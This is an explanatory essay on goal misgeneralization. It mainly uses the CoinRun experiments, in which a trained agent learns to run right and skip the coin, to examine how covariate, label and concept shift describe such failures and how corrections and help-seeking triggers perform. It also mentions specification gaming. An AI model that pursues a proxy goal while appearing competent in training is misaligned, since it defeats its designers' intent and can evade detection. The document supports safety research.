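# Covariate, Label and Concept Shift as Descriptions of Goal Misgeneralization

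## The failure to be classified and the three categories of shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a machine-learning system was trained on and the data it receives in use. Statisticians sort such differences into covariate shift, label shift and concept shift, according to which part of the data's probability distribution changed and which stayed the same. Goal misgeneralization is a failure that can appear under distribution shift, in which a trained agent remains competent but pursues a goal that coincided with the intended one only in training. Statisticians developed the three categories before this failure was known, and they developed them for predictors, which take an input and return a label, rather than for agents, which take actions.

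### Joint distributions and the three shifts

A predictor takes an input X, say a patient's symptoms, and returns a guess at a label Y, say the patient's illness. The joint distribution P(X,Y) gives a probability to every combination of the two: fever with flu, fever without flu, and so on. It splits into factors in two ways:

P(X,Y) = P(X) · P(Y|X) = P(Y) · P(X|Y)

In the first version, P(X) is how often each input occurs and P(Y|X) is how likely each label is given the input. In the second, P(Y) is how common each label is and P(X|Y) is how likely each input is given the label. Both versions always hold mathematically, but Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, match each to a causal direction. The first fits card fraud detection, where the user's behaviour (X) determines whether there is fraud (Y). The second fits medical diagnosis,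 because a disease (Y) causes its symptoms (X).

Moreno-Torres and colleagues define dataset shift as any difference between the joint distributions in training and in testing. This definition is too broad to be useful to a predictor. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, illustrates the problem with a classifier of cats and dogs. If the pictures stay the same but the labels "cat" and "dog" are swapped, nobody could detect the change from the unlabelled pictures alone. A predictor therefore has to assume that some part of the distribution is unchanged, and the categories of shift differ in which part that is.

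- Covariate shift: P(X) changes and P(Y|X) stays the same. ("Covariate" is a statistician's word for an input variable.) Amos Storkey gives an example in Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues' *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, a volume of 2009. The input is a person's smoking habits and the label is whether lung cancer follows within five years. A public smoking ban changes how many people smoke heavily, while the risk that goes with any given habit stays where it was.
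- Label shift: P(Y) changes and P(X|Y) stays the same. In an epidemic more of a doctor's patients have flu, but flu produces the same symptoms as before.
- Concept shift: P(Y|X) changes. The textbook's example is the American soft drink. The drink in the glass is the same everywhere, and the word for it depends on the region.

These categories overlap, as the flu example shows. Suppose that 90% of patients with flu have a fever and 10% of other patients do. In summer, 10 patients in 100 have flu. Nine of them have a fever, and so do nine of the other 90, so a feverish patient has a 50% chance of having flu. In winter, 50 patients in 100 have flu. Of those with a fever, 45 have flu and five do not, so the chance rises to 90%. This is label shift because P(X|Y) did not change, but P(Y|X) did. Covariate and label shift can also hold together. Dive into Deep Learning points out that when the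 input determines the label, the condition for covariate shift holds even if the label causes the input.

Classifying a change in the data as covariate shift does not settle whether a particular model will cope with it. Storkey argues that covariate shift is harmless for anyone who has the true P(Y|X). For example, other people's smoking habits do not alter the risk that goes with one's own. But a trained model has only an approximation to P(Y|X), fitted to the training inputs. The textbook's example of covariate shift is a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs and then given cartoons. A cartoon cat is still a cat, so the labelling rule has not changed, but the classifier may still get it wrong.

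Storkey credits Hidetoshi Shimodaira with the term "covariate shift", which Shimodaira used in 2000 in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*. Shimodaira had in mind cases such as sample surveys, where the sampled inputs have a different distribution from those of the whole population. According to Moreno-Torres and colleagues, the term "dataset shift" first appeared in the 2009 volume. Storkey lists six kinds of shift there, including label shift, which he calls "prior probability shift", but not concept shift. Moreno-Torres and colleagues proposed the name "concept shift" in 2012 to replace the more common "concept drift", so that it would match the other names.

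They also complained, with reason, that the vocabulary is inconsistent. One of the definitions of covariate shift they collected has P(Y|X) changing, although the term usually means that P(Y|X) stays fixed. "Concept shift" is used even more loosely. Michel (2021), in *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing*, reserves it for cases where P(Y|X) changes while P(X) stays fixed, as do Moreno-Torres and colleagues for problems in which the input causes the label. Kimura, Nakamura and Saito (2021), in *SHIFT15M*, define concept drift as a change in either conditional distribution and place no condition on P(X) or P(Y). Taken literally, their definition also covers nearly every covariate shift, because changing P(X) under a fixed P(Y|X) usually changes P(X|Y).

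For classifying failures, the best definition lies between these two and counts any change in P(Y|X) as concept shift, whether or not P(X) also changes. Under the stricter definition, a case in which both change has no name. Moreno-Torres and colleagues set such cases aside because they considered them rarer than the rest and, at the time, impossible to solve, but an agent in a new environment can easily encounter both changes at once. The drawback of the middle definition is that it overlaps with label shift, as in the flu example, where a label shift also changes P(Y|X).

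### How an agent learns without labels

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes the state of its environment and acts, and a reward function, which the designer writes, assigns a number called the reward to what happened. The agent is not given a correct answer for each input. Its policy is the rule that turns what it observes into an action. Its return is the total reward over one run of the task, called an episode, usually with later rewards counting for slightly less. In a video game, each episode takes place in a level, which is one concrete configuration of the environment, and the training distribution determines how likely each level is to come up during training. The training algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the expected return, which is the average return over levels from that distribution, so levels that the distribution never produces do not affect the learned policy.

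### The CoinRun experiment

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) presented what they describe as the first empirical demonstrations of the failure. Their best-known case uses CoinRun, one of the arcade-style games in the Procgen suite. A program generates the levels, and their variety is meant to stop agents from relying on a few memorized routes. The agent starts at the left of the level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. It gets 10 points for reaching the coin, which ends the episode, and 0 for everything else.

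The coin was always at the right-hand end of the training levels, next to a wall, but at a random accessible place in the test levels. The reward function was the same in both, giving 10 for the coin. The agent was a neural network whose only input was the pixels of the current screen. Under the paper's standard settings, it trained for 200 million time steps on 100,000 levels, which took about 30 hours on a single graphics processor.

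On the training levels, the agent ran competently to the end and got the coin. On the test levels, it still handled the enemies and obstacles and reached the end, but it often skipped the coin. Langosco and colleagues found the same behaviour when they repeated the training from different random starting points.

Their explanation is that the agent had learned to move right, not to go to the coin. Reaching the coin was the intended goal, the reward function that the designers wanted the agent to pursue. Moving right was a proxy goal, a different reward function that favours nearly the same behaviour in training but different behaviour in deployment. The 100,000 training levels varied a great deal, but the coin was always at the right-hand end, so nothing in training separated the two goals.

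The agent might have learned to head for the wall at the end of the level rather than to "move right". To separate these hypotheses, Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. The agent reached the wall 114 times and kept moving right every time, which supports "move right". It had been trained with an actor-critic algorithm, in which the actor chooses actions and the critic estimates the expected return from a given state. In the same test, the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, where the coin usually stood in training. Across 950 images from different stages of the levels, the estimate was much higher at the end than elsewhere, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. The critic and the actor therefore had different proxies, neither of which was the coin, and the agent's behaviour reflects the actor's proxy.

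Langosco and colleagues then trained a series of agents, each with a different share of levels in which the coin's position was random, and measured two kinds of failure. In a capability failure, measured on the training environments, the agent dies or gets stuck and reaches neither the coin nor the end. In goal misgeneralization, measured on levels with randomly placed coins, the agent misses the coin but still reaches the end. Randomizing the coin's position in just 2% of the training levels (2,000 of 100,000) made the agents far better at going for the coin, and larger shares helped further. Such a large effect from so small a change suggests that the agent could have learned about the coin all along but had no reason to in the original training levels.

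An agent that ignored the coin would not miss it every time, because the coin sometimes lies on its path. Langosco and colleagues therefore worked out how often an agent would pick up an invisible coin, and from that how often a policy completely blind to the coin would miss it. Even the agent that had trained with the coin always at the end missed it less often than this baseline, so it was not completely blind to the coin. "The agent learned to move right" is a good first description of its behaviour, but it seems to have learned something about the coin as well.

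Why the agent learned to move right is less certain. Langosco and colleagues name two prerequisites for goal misgeneralization. The training environment must be varied enough for the agent to learn robust skills, because otherwise it tends to memorize sequences of actions that fail when anything changes. A proxy must also correlate with the intended goal in training but diverge from it later. They consider these conditions easy to meet but not sufficient, even together. Whether the failure occurs also depends on inductive bias, the tendency of a network and its training algorithm to arrive at one solution among the many that fit the data. They expect learned proxies to rely on simpler features than the intended goal, or to give more frequent feedback. In a CoinRun level, the agent can make progress to the right at nearly every moment, but it is rewarded for the coin only once.

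### Capability failures and wrongly specified rewards

A low score in deployment can mean that an agent has the wrong goal or that it has stopped working. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, produced a clear capability failure by flipping the view of an agent that navigates a three-dimensional world upside down. The agent got stuck in one spot near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. The CoinRun agent, by contrast, keeps its skills and uses them to get somewhere it was not meant to go. Langosco and colleagues think this may be more dangerous, because a capable agent with the wrong goal can steer itself into arbitrarily bad states, whereas an incapable one is dangerous only by accident.

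The reward function is not at fault either. Designers sometimes write a reward that fails to capture what they want, and the agent earns a high score by doing something nobody intended. Shah and colleagues call this specification gaming; reward misspecification is the more general name for the designers' error. The CoinRun agent, by contrast, scores badly under the same reward rule it trained on, because it misses 10 points each time it runs past a coin.

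These two failures can be hard to distinguish. If the designers had rewarded reaching the right-hand end, because the coin was always there, their reward would have agreed with the real one in practically every training episode, and the resulting agent might well have been the same. On the test levels it would have earned full reward while running past coins, and the reward function would have been blamed. The two cases differ in the reward that the designers' rule assigns on levels not included in training. Langosco and colleagues describe the mapping from state to reward in CoinRun as underspecified, meaning that more than one reward function fits the training levels. They compare this to a known difficulty in inverse reinforcement learning, where an observer tries to infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour and may find several that fit equally well. A designer can thus give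 correct feedback in every training episode and still leave open which goal the agent will pursue.

Langosco and colleagues moved the coin between training and testing but left the reward function unchanged. This looks like covariate shift, since the screens are different but a coin still gives a reward of 10. But the right-hand end of the level used to predict the reward and no longer does, which looks more like concept shift. Which category does the failure belong to, and what would we still not know about it if we knew only the category?

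## Choosing the input and the label

Whether a change in the levels counts as covariate, label or concept shift can depend on what we take the input X and the label Y to be. A predictor's training data already consist of inputs paired with labels, so there is little to decide. An agent has only observations, actions and rewards, so we have to choose X and Y before we can classify its failure. Shah and colleagues take X to be the state, or the history of observations, and Y to be the action. Other choices are just as defensible. Y could be the reward, or the place where the agent should go, and X could be the whole screen or only the part that the agent uses.

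### The five-position example

A simplified version of CoinRun makes this easy to check by hand. Each level has a layout L (its floors, obstacles and enemies) and a coin in cell C, one of five cells numbered 1 to 5 from left to right. In each episode the agent goes to one cell and gets a reward of 1 if the coin is there and 0 if not. Unlike the real CoinRun agent, it cannot pick up a coin on the way. The correct destination Y is therefore equal to C.

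The coin is always in cell 5 in training and is equally likely to be in any of the five cells in deployment. The level generator draws the layout without regard to the coin's position, and in the same way in both settings, so L and C are independent and P(L) stays the same.

Suppose training produces an agent that always goes to cell 5. It gets the reward in every training level but in only 20% of deployment levels. An agent that goes to the coin would get the reward in all training and deployment levels. The two agents behave identically in training, so their training rewards don't distinguish them.

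### The full observation as the input

If the input X is everything on the screen, (L, C), and the label Y is the correct destination, then the change from training to deployment is covariate shift. P(X) changes because the coin is always in cell 5 in training but can also be in cells 1 to 4 in deployment. P(Y|X) stays the same because the correct destination is the coin's cell in both settings.

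When a fixed rule gives the label for each input, P(Y|X) is 1 for that label and 0 for every other, however often the input comes up. Tasche (2022) notes in *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* that any two distributions then meet the condition for covariate shift. So when we call the coin example covariate shift, we are saying only that the screen shows where the coin is and that the rule for the destination is fixed.

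The example can also be read as label shift, where the label produces the image much as a disease produces symptoms. In this reading, the program first picks a destination and then draws a level with the coin there. P(Y) changes from putting all its probability on cell 5 to spreading it evenly over five cells. P(X|Y) stays the same because a level drawn for destination 3, for example, has its coin in cell 3 and a layout from P(L) in either setting.

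Both descriptions are correct. Under covariate shift, the ratio of an input-label pair's probability in deployment to its probability in training depends only on the input, because P(Y|X) cancels out. Under label shift, this ratio depends only on the label, because P(X|Y) cancels out. Both shifts can hold together if the input ratio equals the label ratio for every pair that occurs.

The flu example cannot be both label shift and covariate shift. Flu becomes five times as common in winter while its absence becomes less common, so no single factor fits both the feverish patients who have flu and those who do not. When the label is deterministic, each input has only one label, so both descriptions hold if inputs with the same label change in frequency by the same factor. This is true in the coin example, where every level with the coin in cell 5 becomes one fifth as common, whatever its layout.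 If deployment also had harder layouts, P(X|Y) would change, and the shift would still be covariate shift but no longer label shift.

*A Primer on Domain Adaptation* (2020) explains covariate shift as the result of selecting training examples by their features, and label shift as the result of selecting them by their labels. A designer who uses only training levels with the coin in cell 5 does both at once, because the coin's cell is both a feature of the screen and the label.

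### Reward as the label

Now let X be whether the agent reached the end of the level (cell 5), and let Y be the reward. For the agent that always goes to cell 5, P(reward | end) is 1 in training and 0.2 in deployment, which is concept shift. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) uses a stricter definition that also requires P(X) to stay the same. This case meets it, because the agent reaches the end in every episode of both settings.

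The agent that goes to the coin gives a different result with the same variables and levels. In deployment it reaches the end in 20% of episodes, but the coin is there whenever it does, so P(reward | end) is 1 in both settings and P(X) changes instead. P(reward | end) drops to 0.2 for any agent that chooses its cell without regard to the coin, including one that chooses at random.

This complication arises because an agent's actions help determine its data. A similar problem can occur with predictors once people act on their predictions. In an example from Dive into Deep Learning, a lender finds that applicants in Oxford shoes repay their loans more often than applicants in sneakers, and starts lending on that basis. Soon every applicant wears Oxfords, but the applicants are no more creditworthy than before.

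Comparing levels instead of episodes is one way to keep the agent out of the description. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) treats the shift as a change in the distribution of levels, with the intended goal and the proxy goal held fixed. The shift is "proxy-distinguishing" if most deployment levels distinguish the two goals but most training levels do not. In the five-position example, the goals of reaching the coin and reaching the end coincide on every training level and differ on 80% of the deployment levels, whichever agent plays them.

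### When the agent discards the coin

A neural network may keep and act on only some features of the observation, and those features make up its representation. Suppose it keeps the layout and drops the coin, so X is just L, and let Y again be the correct destination. In training, the correct destination is always 5, whatever the layout. In deployment, each of the five destinations has probability 0.2 given the same layout. P(L) has not changed but P(Y|L) has, so this is concept shift. The coin's cell is now the kind of "unknown context" that, as Michel reports, earlier researchers suspected of causing concept shift.

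The same change in the levels is therefore covariate shift if the input is the full screen the agent observes, and concept shift if the input is only the layout the agent keeps. Some rule based on the full screen finds the coin in every level of both settings, but the agent has failed to learn it. No such rule exists for the layout alone, so an agent that keeps only the layout will find the coin in one deployment level in five, whatever it does. Researchers would need to measure whether a trained network has actually discarded the information about the coin.

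Tasche calls covariate shift "fragile" because it can disappear in this way when one drops part of the input. He also proves when dropping information preserves covariate shift. The remaining information has to be "sufficient", meaning that in training it gives the same label probabilities as the full input does. Every deployment distribution that satisfied covariate shift before then still satisfies it, as long as it contains no inputs that were impossible in training.

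The five-position example falls outside that guarantee because 80% of deployment levels could never have come up in training. The layout still passes the test of sufficiency, since the destination in training is always cell 5 and adding the coin's cell does not change the prediction. Now suppose that the coin's position is random in 2% of the training levels, as in one of the CoinRun experiments. The probability that the destination is cell 5 is 98.4% given only the layout, but either 100% or 0% given the coin's cell as well. The layout now fails the test, and an agent that ignores the coin misses it in 1.6% of training levels.

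Label shift is more robust because, as Tasche points out, it still holds after any loss of information from the input. In the layout-only case, for example, the layouts among levels with a given destination follow P(L) in both settings, so P(X|Y) is unchanged while P(Y) changes. This case is both label shift and concept shift, like the flu example. But since label shift holds with or without the coin in the input, we cannot use it to tell whether the agent has kept enough information to find the coin.

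Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019), in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, give an example in which the choice of features matters even more. The inputs are points in a square, and the label is whether a point lies in the upper or lower half. All training points lie in the upper left and lower right quarters, and all deployment points lie in the other two. If the input is both coordinates, the shift is covariate shift. If it is only the horizontal coordinate, the shift is concept shift, because points on the left are in the upper half in training and in the lower half in deployment. A model that relied on this coordinate would always be right in training and always wrong in deployment. If the input is only the vertical coordinate, there is no shift. But either coordinate predicts the label perfectly in training, and each has the same distribution in training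 and deployment, so one could not tell which coordinate to keep, even with unlabelled deployment points.

In the five-position example, choosing different features changes how we classify the shift but cannot remove it. *When Invariant Representation Learning Meets Label Shift* (2024) proves that if P(Y) changes, no transformation of the input can make the joint distribution the same in both settings. P(Y) stays the same in the square example, where half the points have each label throughout, but in the five-position example the share of levels with destination 5 falls from 100% to 20%.

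### Dividing the shift between the categories

One can put numbers on this with a formula from Federici, Tomioka and Forré (2021), in *An Information-theoretic Approach to Distribution Shifts*. Mix the training and deployment data together, and let T record which of the two an example came from. Then

I(X,Y; T) = I(X; T) + I(Y; T | X)

where I is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another, measured in bits. The left-hand side is the total shift: how much one learns about an example's origin from seeing its input and label. The first term on the right is what the input reveals, and Federici and colleagues treat it as the amount of covariate shift. The second is what the label adds once the input is known, which they treat as the amount of concept shift.

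For the five-position example, mix equal numbers of training and deployment levels. Before one looks at a level, the uncertainty about its origin is one bit. In 60% of the mixture the coin is in cell 5, and five in six of these levels come from training, which leaves 0.65 bits of uncertainty. In the other 40% the coin is elsewhere, so the level must come from deployment and there is no uncertainty left. The average that remains is 0.6 × 0.65 = 0.39 bits. The coin's cell therefore reveals 0.61 bits, and this is the total shift. How it divides depends on X:

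| Input X (with the correct destination as Y) | Covariate shift (bits) | Concept shift (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Layout and coin's cell | 0.61 | 0 |
| Layout, and whether the coin is in cells 4–5 | 0.40 | 0.21 |
| Layout only | 0 | 0.61 |

The middle row is for a network that detects only roughly where the coin is. The probability that the coin is in cells 4–5 falls from 1 to 0.4, so P(X) changes. If the coin is there, the probability that the destination is cell 5 falls from 1 to 0.5, so P(Y|X) changes too. This is not concept shift under the strict definition, which requires P(X) to stay the same. It is still label shift, even without information about the coin's exact cell. This may be the most realistic of the three cases, because the real CoinRun agent was not completely blind to the coin.

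Federici and colleagues prove that if there is any concept shift, a sufficiently flexible model that fits the training distribution must make errors in deployment. However, a model can also make errors in deployment without concept shift. The agent that always goes to cell 5 fails in 80% of deployment levels, even though there is no concept shift when X is the full screen.

### Where the training data run out

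That zero is somewhat doubtful, because a screen with the coin in cell 3 lies outside the support of the training distribution, which is the set of situations that have non-zero probability under it. P(Y|X) is P(X,Y) divided by P(X), which for this screen is zero divided by zero, so it is undefined. The training data therefore don't support the claim that the correct destination for this screen was cell 3 all along.

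Chen and Xia (2026) show in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* that if the deployment distribution reaches outside the training support, the average of a training-time conditional probability over the deployment inputs can take arbitrary values. In the five-position example, "the destination is the coin's cell" and "the destination is cell 5" both fit every training level. If we take the first as the training rule, it agrees with the deployment rule on every deployment level, but if we take the second, it disagrees on 80% of them. Chen and Xia redefine concept shift so that it has a definite value in such cases.

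The formal definition of covariate shift does not settle the matter either. Tasche considers the extreme case where no deployment input could have appeared in training. A single rule can then always match the training labels on the training inputs and the deployment labels on the deployment inputs, so the case meets the definition. But nobody could learn the whole rule from the training data.

The measure in bits has the same weakness. A screen with the coin in cell 3 can only come from deployment, so no label can add information about its origin. The amount of concept shift would still be zero if the designers decided that in deployment the correct destination was cell 1 whenever the coin was not in cell 5.

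The designer has to supply what the data lack. In CoinRun the reward function is a program, and anyone can place a coin somewhere new, run the program and see that it still gives 10 points. The claim that P(Y|X) does not change rests on that program, or on the intention behind it. Consider three designers who use the same training levels:

- Ana wants the agent to reach the coin, in training and in deployment. The change in the levels is covariate shift, and an agent that always goes to cell 5 fails in 80% of deployment levels.
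- Ben wants the agent to reach the end of the level in both. For him the correct destination is always 5, so P(Y|X) does not change and this is covariate shift as well, but the same agent succeeds every time.
- Clara wants the end in training and changes her mind before deployment, where she wants the coin. This is concept shift.

Ana and Ben have the same category but opposite results. Ana and Clara have different categories, but their labelled data are identical in both settings, so no amount of data could show which category is right. They differ only in what they intend for levels that never came up in training.

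A reward function is a weaker guide if the system learned it from people. *GIFT* (2026) studies robots that learn reward functions from human input, and warns that such a function may assign arbitrary or misleading values to states that its training did not cover. The function still returns a number for such a state, but one would have to ask the people what they wanted there.

A designer may not have decided which label is correct. In one experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then tested it in mazes that contained a yellow gem and a red line. The agent went for the gem 89% of the time, excluding cases where it had to pass through the red line on the way. They call this goal misgeneralization if the agent "is meant to collect lines and not gems". If the designer wanted yellow things, the agent was mostly right. If the designer had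 never thought about it, these mazes have no correct destination, so there is no P(Y|X) to compare with the one in training. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) records what trained agents choose when placed in unfamiliar environments with two objects. The results describe the agents' preferences, but they can't determine the correct label if the designer hasn't chosen one.

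### How to report a category

Anyone who reports a category should name X, Y and the two populations they are comparing. If the populations consist of episodes rather than levels, the report should also name the agent that produced the episodes. If the deployment population includes inputs outside the training support, the report should also give the source of the labels for those inputs.

This explains how the same change in CoinRun can be both covariate shift and concept shift. If X is the full screen and Y is the coin's location, moving from levels with the coin at the right-hand end to levels with the coin at a random place is covariate shift, because the reward function rewards reaching the coin wherever it is. If X is instead whether the agent reached the end and Y is the reward, the change between the trained agent's episodes on those two sets of levels is concept shift, because reaching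 the end no longer guarantees a reward.

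## Checking each category's conditions, tests and remedies

Under covariate or label shift, part of the distribution stays the same, so a model can be corrected using unlabeled deployment data. Concept shift leaves no fixed part that can be used this way, so a correction needs labels. The corrections also have other conditions, and the five-position example fails to meet several of them.

### Covariate shift and importance weights

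The usual check for a change in P(X) is a two-sample test. It compares a set of training inputs with a set of deployment inputs and gives the probability of a difference at least that large if both came from the same distribution. In the five-position example, the change is easy to detect if the test uses the full screen. The coin is always in cell 5 in training, so one deployment level with the coin elsewhere proves that the inputs have changed, and three deployment levels will include at least one such level with probability 99.2%. A test that uses only the layouts can't detect a change, because P(L) is the same in both settings. Neither version checks whether P(Y|X) has stayed the same, since neither uses labels.

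The standard correction is Shimodaira's importance weighting. Each training input x gets the weight

w(x) = P_deployment(x) / P_training(x)

so an input that is ten times as common in deployment as in training counts ten times over. The training probability cancels when one averages over the training data, which leaves the average over deployment. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, note that practitioners use this correction when the two distributions share support. In the five-position example, the weights depend only on the coin's cell:

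| | Each of cells 1–4 | Cell 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment probability | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Training probability, no randomized levels | 0 | 1 |
| Weight, no randomized levels | undefined | 0.2 |
| Training probability, 2% randomized levels | 0.004 | 0.984 |
| Weight, 2% randomized levels | 50 | 0.203 |

Without randomized levels, every training level gets a weight of 0.2. Equal weights do not change which policy scores best, so weighted training would produce the same agent as unweighted training. Weighting would not reveal the failure either, because the agent that always goes to cell 5 makes no errors on the training levels. The only warning is that the weights average 0.2 instead of 1, since training never produced 80% of the deployment levels. Software that rescales the weights to average 1 would remove this warning.

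With 2% of the training levels randomized, importance weighting gives the right evaluation. The agent that always goes to cell 5 succeeds on 98.4% of the training levels. Each success has a weight of 0.203, so the agent's weighted success rate is 20%, the same as its success rate in deployment.

Weighting the training levels makes the effective sample much smaller. A common rule of thumb estimates the effective sample size by dividing the number of examples by the mean square of their weights, provided that the weights average 1. Here the mean square is 4 × 0.004 × 50² + 0.984 × 0.203², or about 40, so 100,000 training levels give about as much information as 2,500 levels drawn from deployment. Most of that information comes from the 1,600 levels with the coin in cells 1 to 4, which carry 80% of the total weight. A sample of only 100 levels has a one in five chance of including none of these,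 in which case the agent's estimated failure rate would be zero.

### Weighting a flexible network

Importance weights that give a correct evaluation of an agent may still do little to help train a better one. Byrd and Lipton trained networks to tell cats from dogs on 5,000 images of each, weighting one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other. The weights had a large effect early in training, but after 1,000 passes through the data they no longer clearly affected the share of images that an unregularized network classified as dogs.

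On an average test image, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models agreed on the label. Networks trained with the same weighting but different random starting points agreed 78% of the time. The first figure uses a majority vote over nine starting points for each weighting, which would have smoothed out some differences. Even so, there is little sign that a 256-fold change in weighting mattered more than the random start.

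A simple model often has to make errors somewhere, and the importance weights determine where. A network that can classify every training example correctly does not face this trade-off. Byrd and Lipton took their hypothesis from earlier theory about linear classifiers. When a straight boundary can separate the two classes, ordinary training gradually approaches the boundary with the widest margin. That boundary depends on where the examples lie, not on how heavily each one is weighted. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) formally analyzed this effect for deep networks in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*. According to *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024), their results suggest that when training stops after finitely many steps, the benefit of weighting depends on both its effect on the margin and how well it balances the two distributions.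 A small replication, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), also found that the effect of weighting faded as training went on.

Byrd and Lipton recovered some of the effect of importance weights with L2 regularization, which penalizes large parameters, and with batch normalization, which rescales the signals between layers. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not help. They were uneasy about relying on regularization because its strength then determines how much the importance weights matter, and nobody knows how to choose that strength for a given shift.

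In the five-position example with 2% randomized levels, at least two rules succeed on every training level. One is to go to the coin. Another is to go to cell 5 by default and memorize the right cell for each of the 1,600 layouts where the coin is elsewhere. Both rules have zero error under any weights, so weighting cannot make either one score better than the other, though it may affect which one the network learns first. Byrd and Lipton studied classifiers with weighted classes, so it is uncertain how far their results carry over to agents. But the improvement in CoinRun at 2% came from adding levels, without any weighting, and the method in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* also works by changing which levels are used for training.

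### Label shift and the confusion matrix

*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) describes a clinic that trains a pneumonia predictor on X-rays, 0.1% of which come from patients with pneumonia. For several months the predictor flags about 0.1% of patients, but in January it flags 5%. Since the predictor is the same, the patients must have changed. The clinic wants to know how many of them actually have pneumonia, but it has no new diagnoses.

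Lipton and colleagues' method, black-box shift estimation, estimates the new label frequencies from the predictor's known error rates. In the flu example, suppose the predictor predicts "flu" whenever a patient has a fever, and that 90% of patients with flu and 10% of other patients have one. If a fraction q of patients have flu, the predictor should predict "flu" for a fraction 0.9q + 0.1(1 − q). If it predicts "flu" for 34% of this month's patients, then q is 30%. This works because label shift leaves P(X|Y) unchanged, so the predictor's error rates for each true label are also unchanged.

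With more than two labels, the same calculation uses a confusion matrix C. The entry in row i and column j is the probability, in training, that the predictor answers i and the true label is j. Let μ be the list of frequencies with which the predictor gives each answer in deployment, and let w be the list of label weights, P_deployment(y) / P_training(y). Then

μ = C w, so w = C⁻¹ μ

The method requires that P(X|Y) be the same in both settings, that every label in deployment also occur in training, and that C be invertible. C is invertible when the predictor's answers differ enough from label to label to determine w, even if the predictor is inaccurate.

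The five-position example meets the first condition. Without randomized levels, it fails the second because destinations 1 to 4 never occur in training. Even a predictor that always found the coin would then have a matrix with only one non-zero entry.

Randomizing 2% of the levels supplies the missing labels. A predictor that finds the coin then has a matrix with 0.004 in the first four diagonal positions, 0.984 in the fifth and zeros elsewhere. In deployment it predicts each cell 20% of the time, so the method returns weights of 50 for cells 1 to 4 and 0.203 for cell 5. These match the covariate-shift weights, as they should when both descriptions hold. In 100,000 training levels, the coin is in each of the first four cells about 400 times, which is enough to estimate each of their weights to within about 5%.

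The predictor that always answers "cell 5" gives a matrix whose first four rows are zero and whose last row is (0.004, 0.004, 0.004, 0.004, 0.984). This matrix has rank one, so the five equations reduce to one, which requires only that the deployment probabilities of the five destinations add up to 1. Every deployment distribution satisfies that equation.

Lipton and colleagues acknowledge that the technique is invalid when a predictor cannot distinguish some of the labels. If the matrix is too close to singular (having no inverse), their algorithm sets all the weights to 1, which makes no correction. Their test for label shift fails as well. It compares the predictor's answers in training and deployment, and this predictor answers "cell 5" every time in both. The agent's failure therefore prevents the test from detecting that the share of levels with destination 5 has fallen from 98.4% to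 20%.

The method can sometimes still work if it uses the predictor's probabilities instead of its final answers. For example, a network might always choose cell 5 but give it a slightly lower probability when the coin is in cell 3. This may be realistic for the CoinRun agent, which did not ignore the coin completely, but it cannot work for a network that has discarded all information about the coin. The designer could also train a separate predictor to locate the coin, but would have to anticipate that the coin's position might change and would still need training levels with the coin in other places.

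Lipton and colleagues also suggest checking the first condition by reweighting the training inputs with the estimated label weights and comparing them with the deployment inputs. If deployment had harder layouts as well as moved coins, the two sets would still differ after reweighting. But this check also needs usable weights and a comparison that includes the relevant features of the screen.

### Concept shift and labelled deployment data

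Lipton and colleagues point out that correcting for a shift is impossible without some assumption about how the joint distribution changes. If P(Y|X) may have changed in any way, a user cannot tell how from unlabelled inputs. The user has to collect labels in deployment, compare them with the labels that the training relation would predict, and retrain if they differ.

A few labels would detect the failure in the five-position example. If X is only the layout, the correct destination is always 5 in training, so a single deployment level with a different destination shows that P(Y|X) has changed. But retraining would not help much unless the network started using the coin.

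If X is the full screen, the designer has to supply the labels. For a screen with the coin in cell 3, Ana would give the label 3 and Ben would give 5, so one label is enough to tell which goal the agent should pursue. That label cannot distinguish Ana's covariate shift from Clara's concept shift, but the difference does not matter for correcting the agent, since Ana and Clara both now want the coin.

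Rewards can also serve as labels if someone computes them in deployment. The first episode in which the agent reached the end without a reward would show that P(reward | end) had changed, but by then the agent would already have failed. An agent that asked an expert before acting could get the label in time, if it knew when to ask.

### Asking for help in CoinRun

Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* describes experiments that test this idea on goal misgeneralization. Tu Trinh led the first in 2024. She and her colleagues repeated the CoinRun set-up of Langosco and colleagues, and also trained an expert on the test environment. Whenever the agent asked for help, the expert chose the agent's action for that time step.

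The experiments covered 1,000 random seeds, the numbers from which CoinRun generates its levels. Trinh and her colleagues compared asking at random with two kinds of trigger:

- Uncertainty: the agent asks when its own output suggests low confidence, for example when even its most probable action has a probability below some threshold.
- Anomaly detection: the agent asks when the observation looks unlike those from training. The researchers used Deep SVDD, a network that learns to map normal observations into a small sphere. The further an observation lands from the centre, the more anomalous it is.

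Asking for help consistently improved performance, but the triggers based on the agent's internal state fired too late. The agent ran past the coin without asking and only requested help at the far wall, where the level would normally have ended. The expert could still take it back to the coin, but a request that late would be useless in a task where the first mistake was irreversible.

To find out why, Trinh and her colleagues trained two more policies for deciding when to ask for help, this time on the test environment. The policy that used the screen asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was visible and never when it was not. The policy that used the agent's internal features asked 6.1% of the time when the coin was visible and 13.4% of the time when it was not. Both could have learned that a visible coin was a good reason to ask, but only the one that used the screen did. Trinh and her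 colleagues inferred that the agent's representation does not include the coin.

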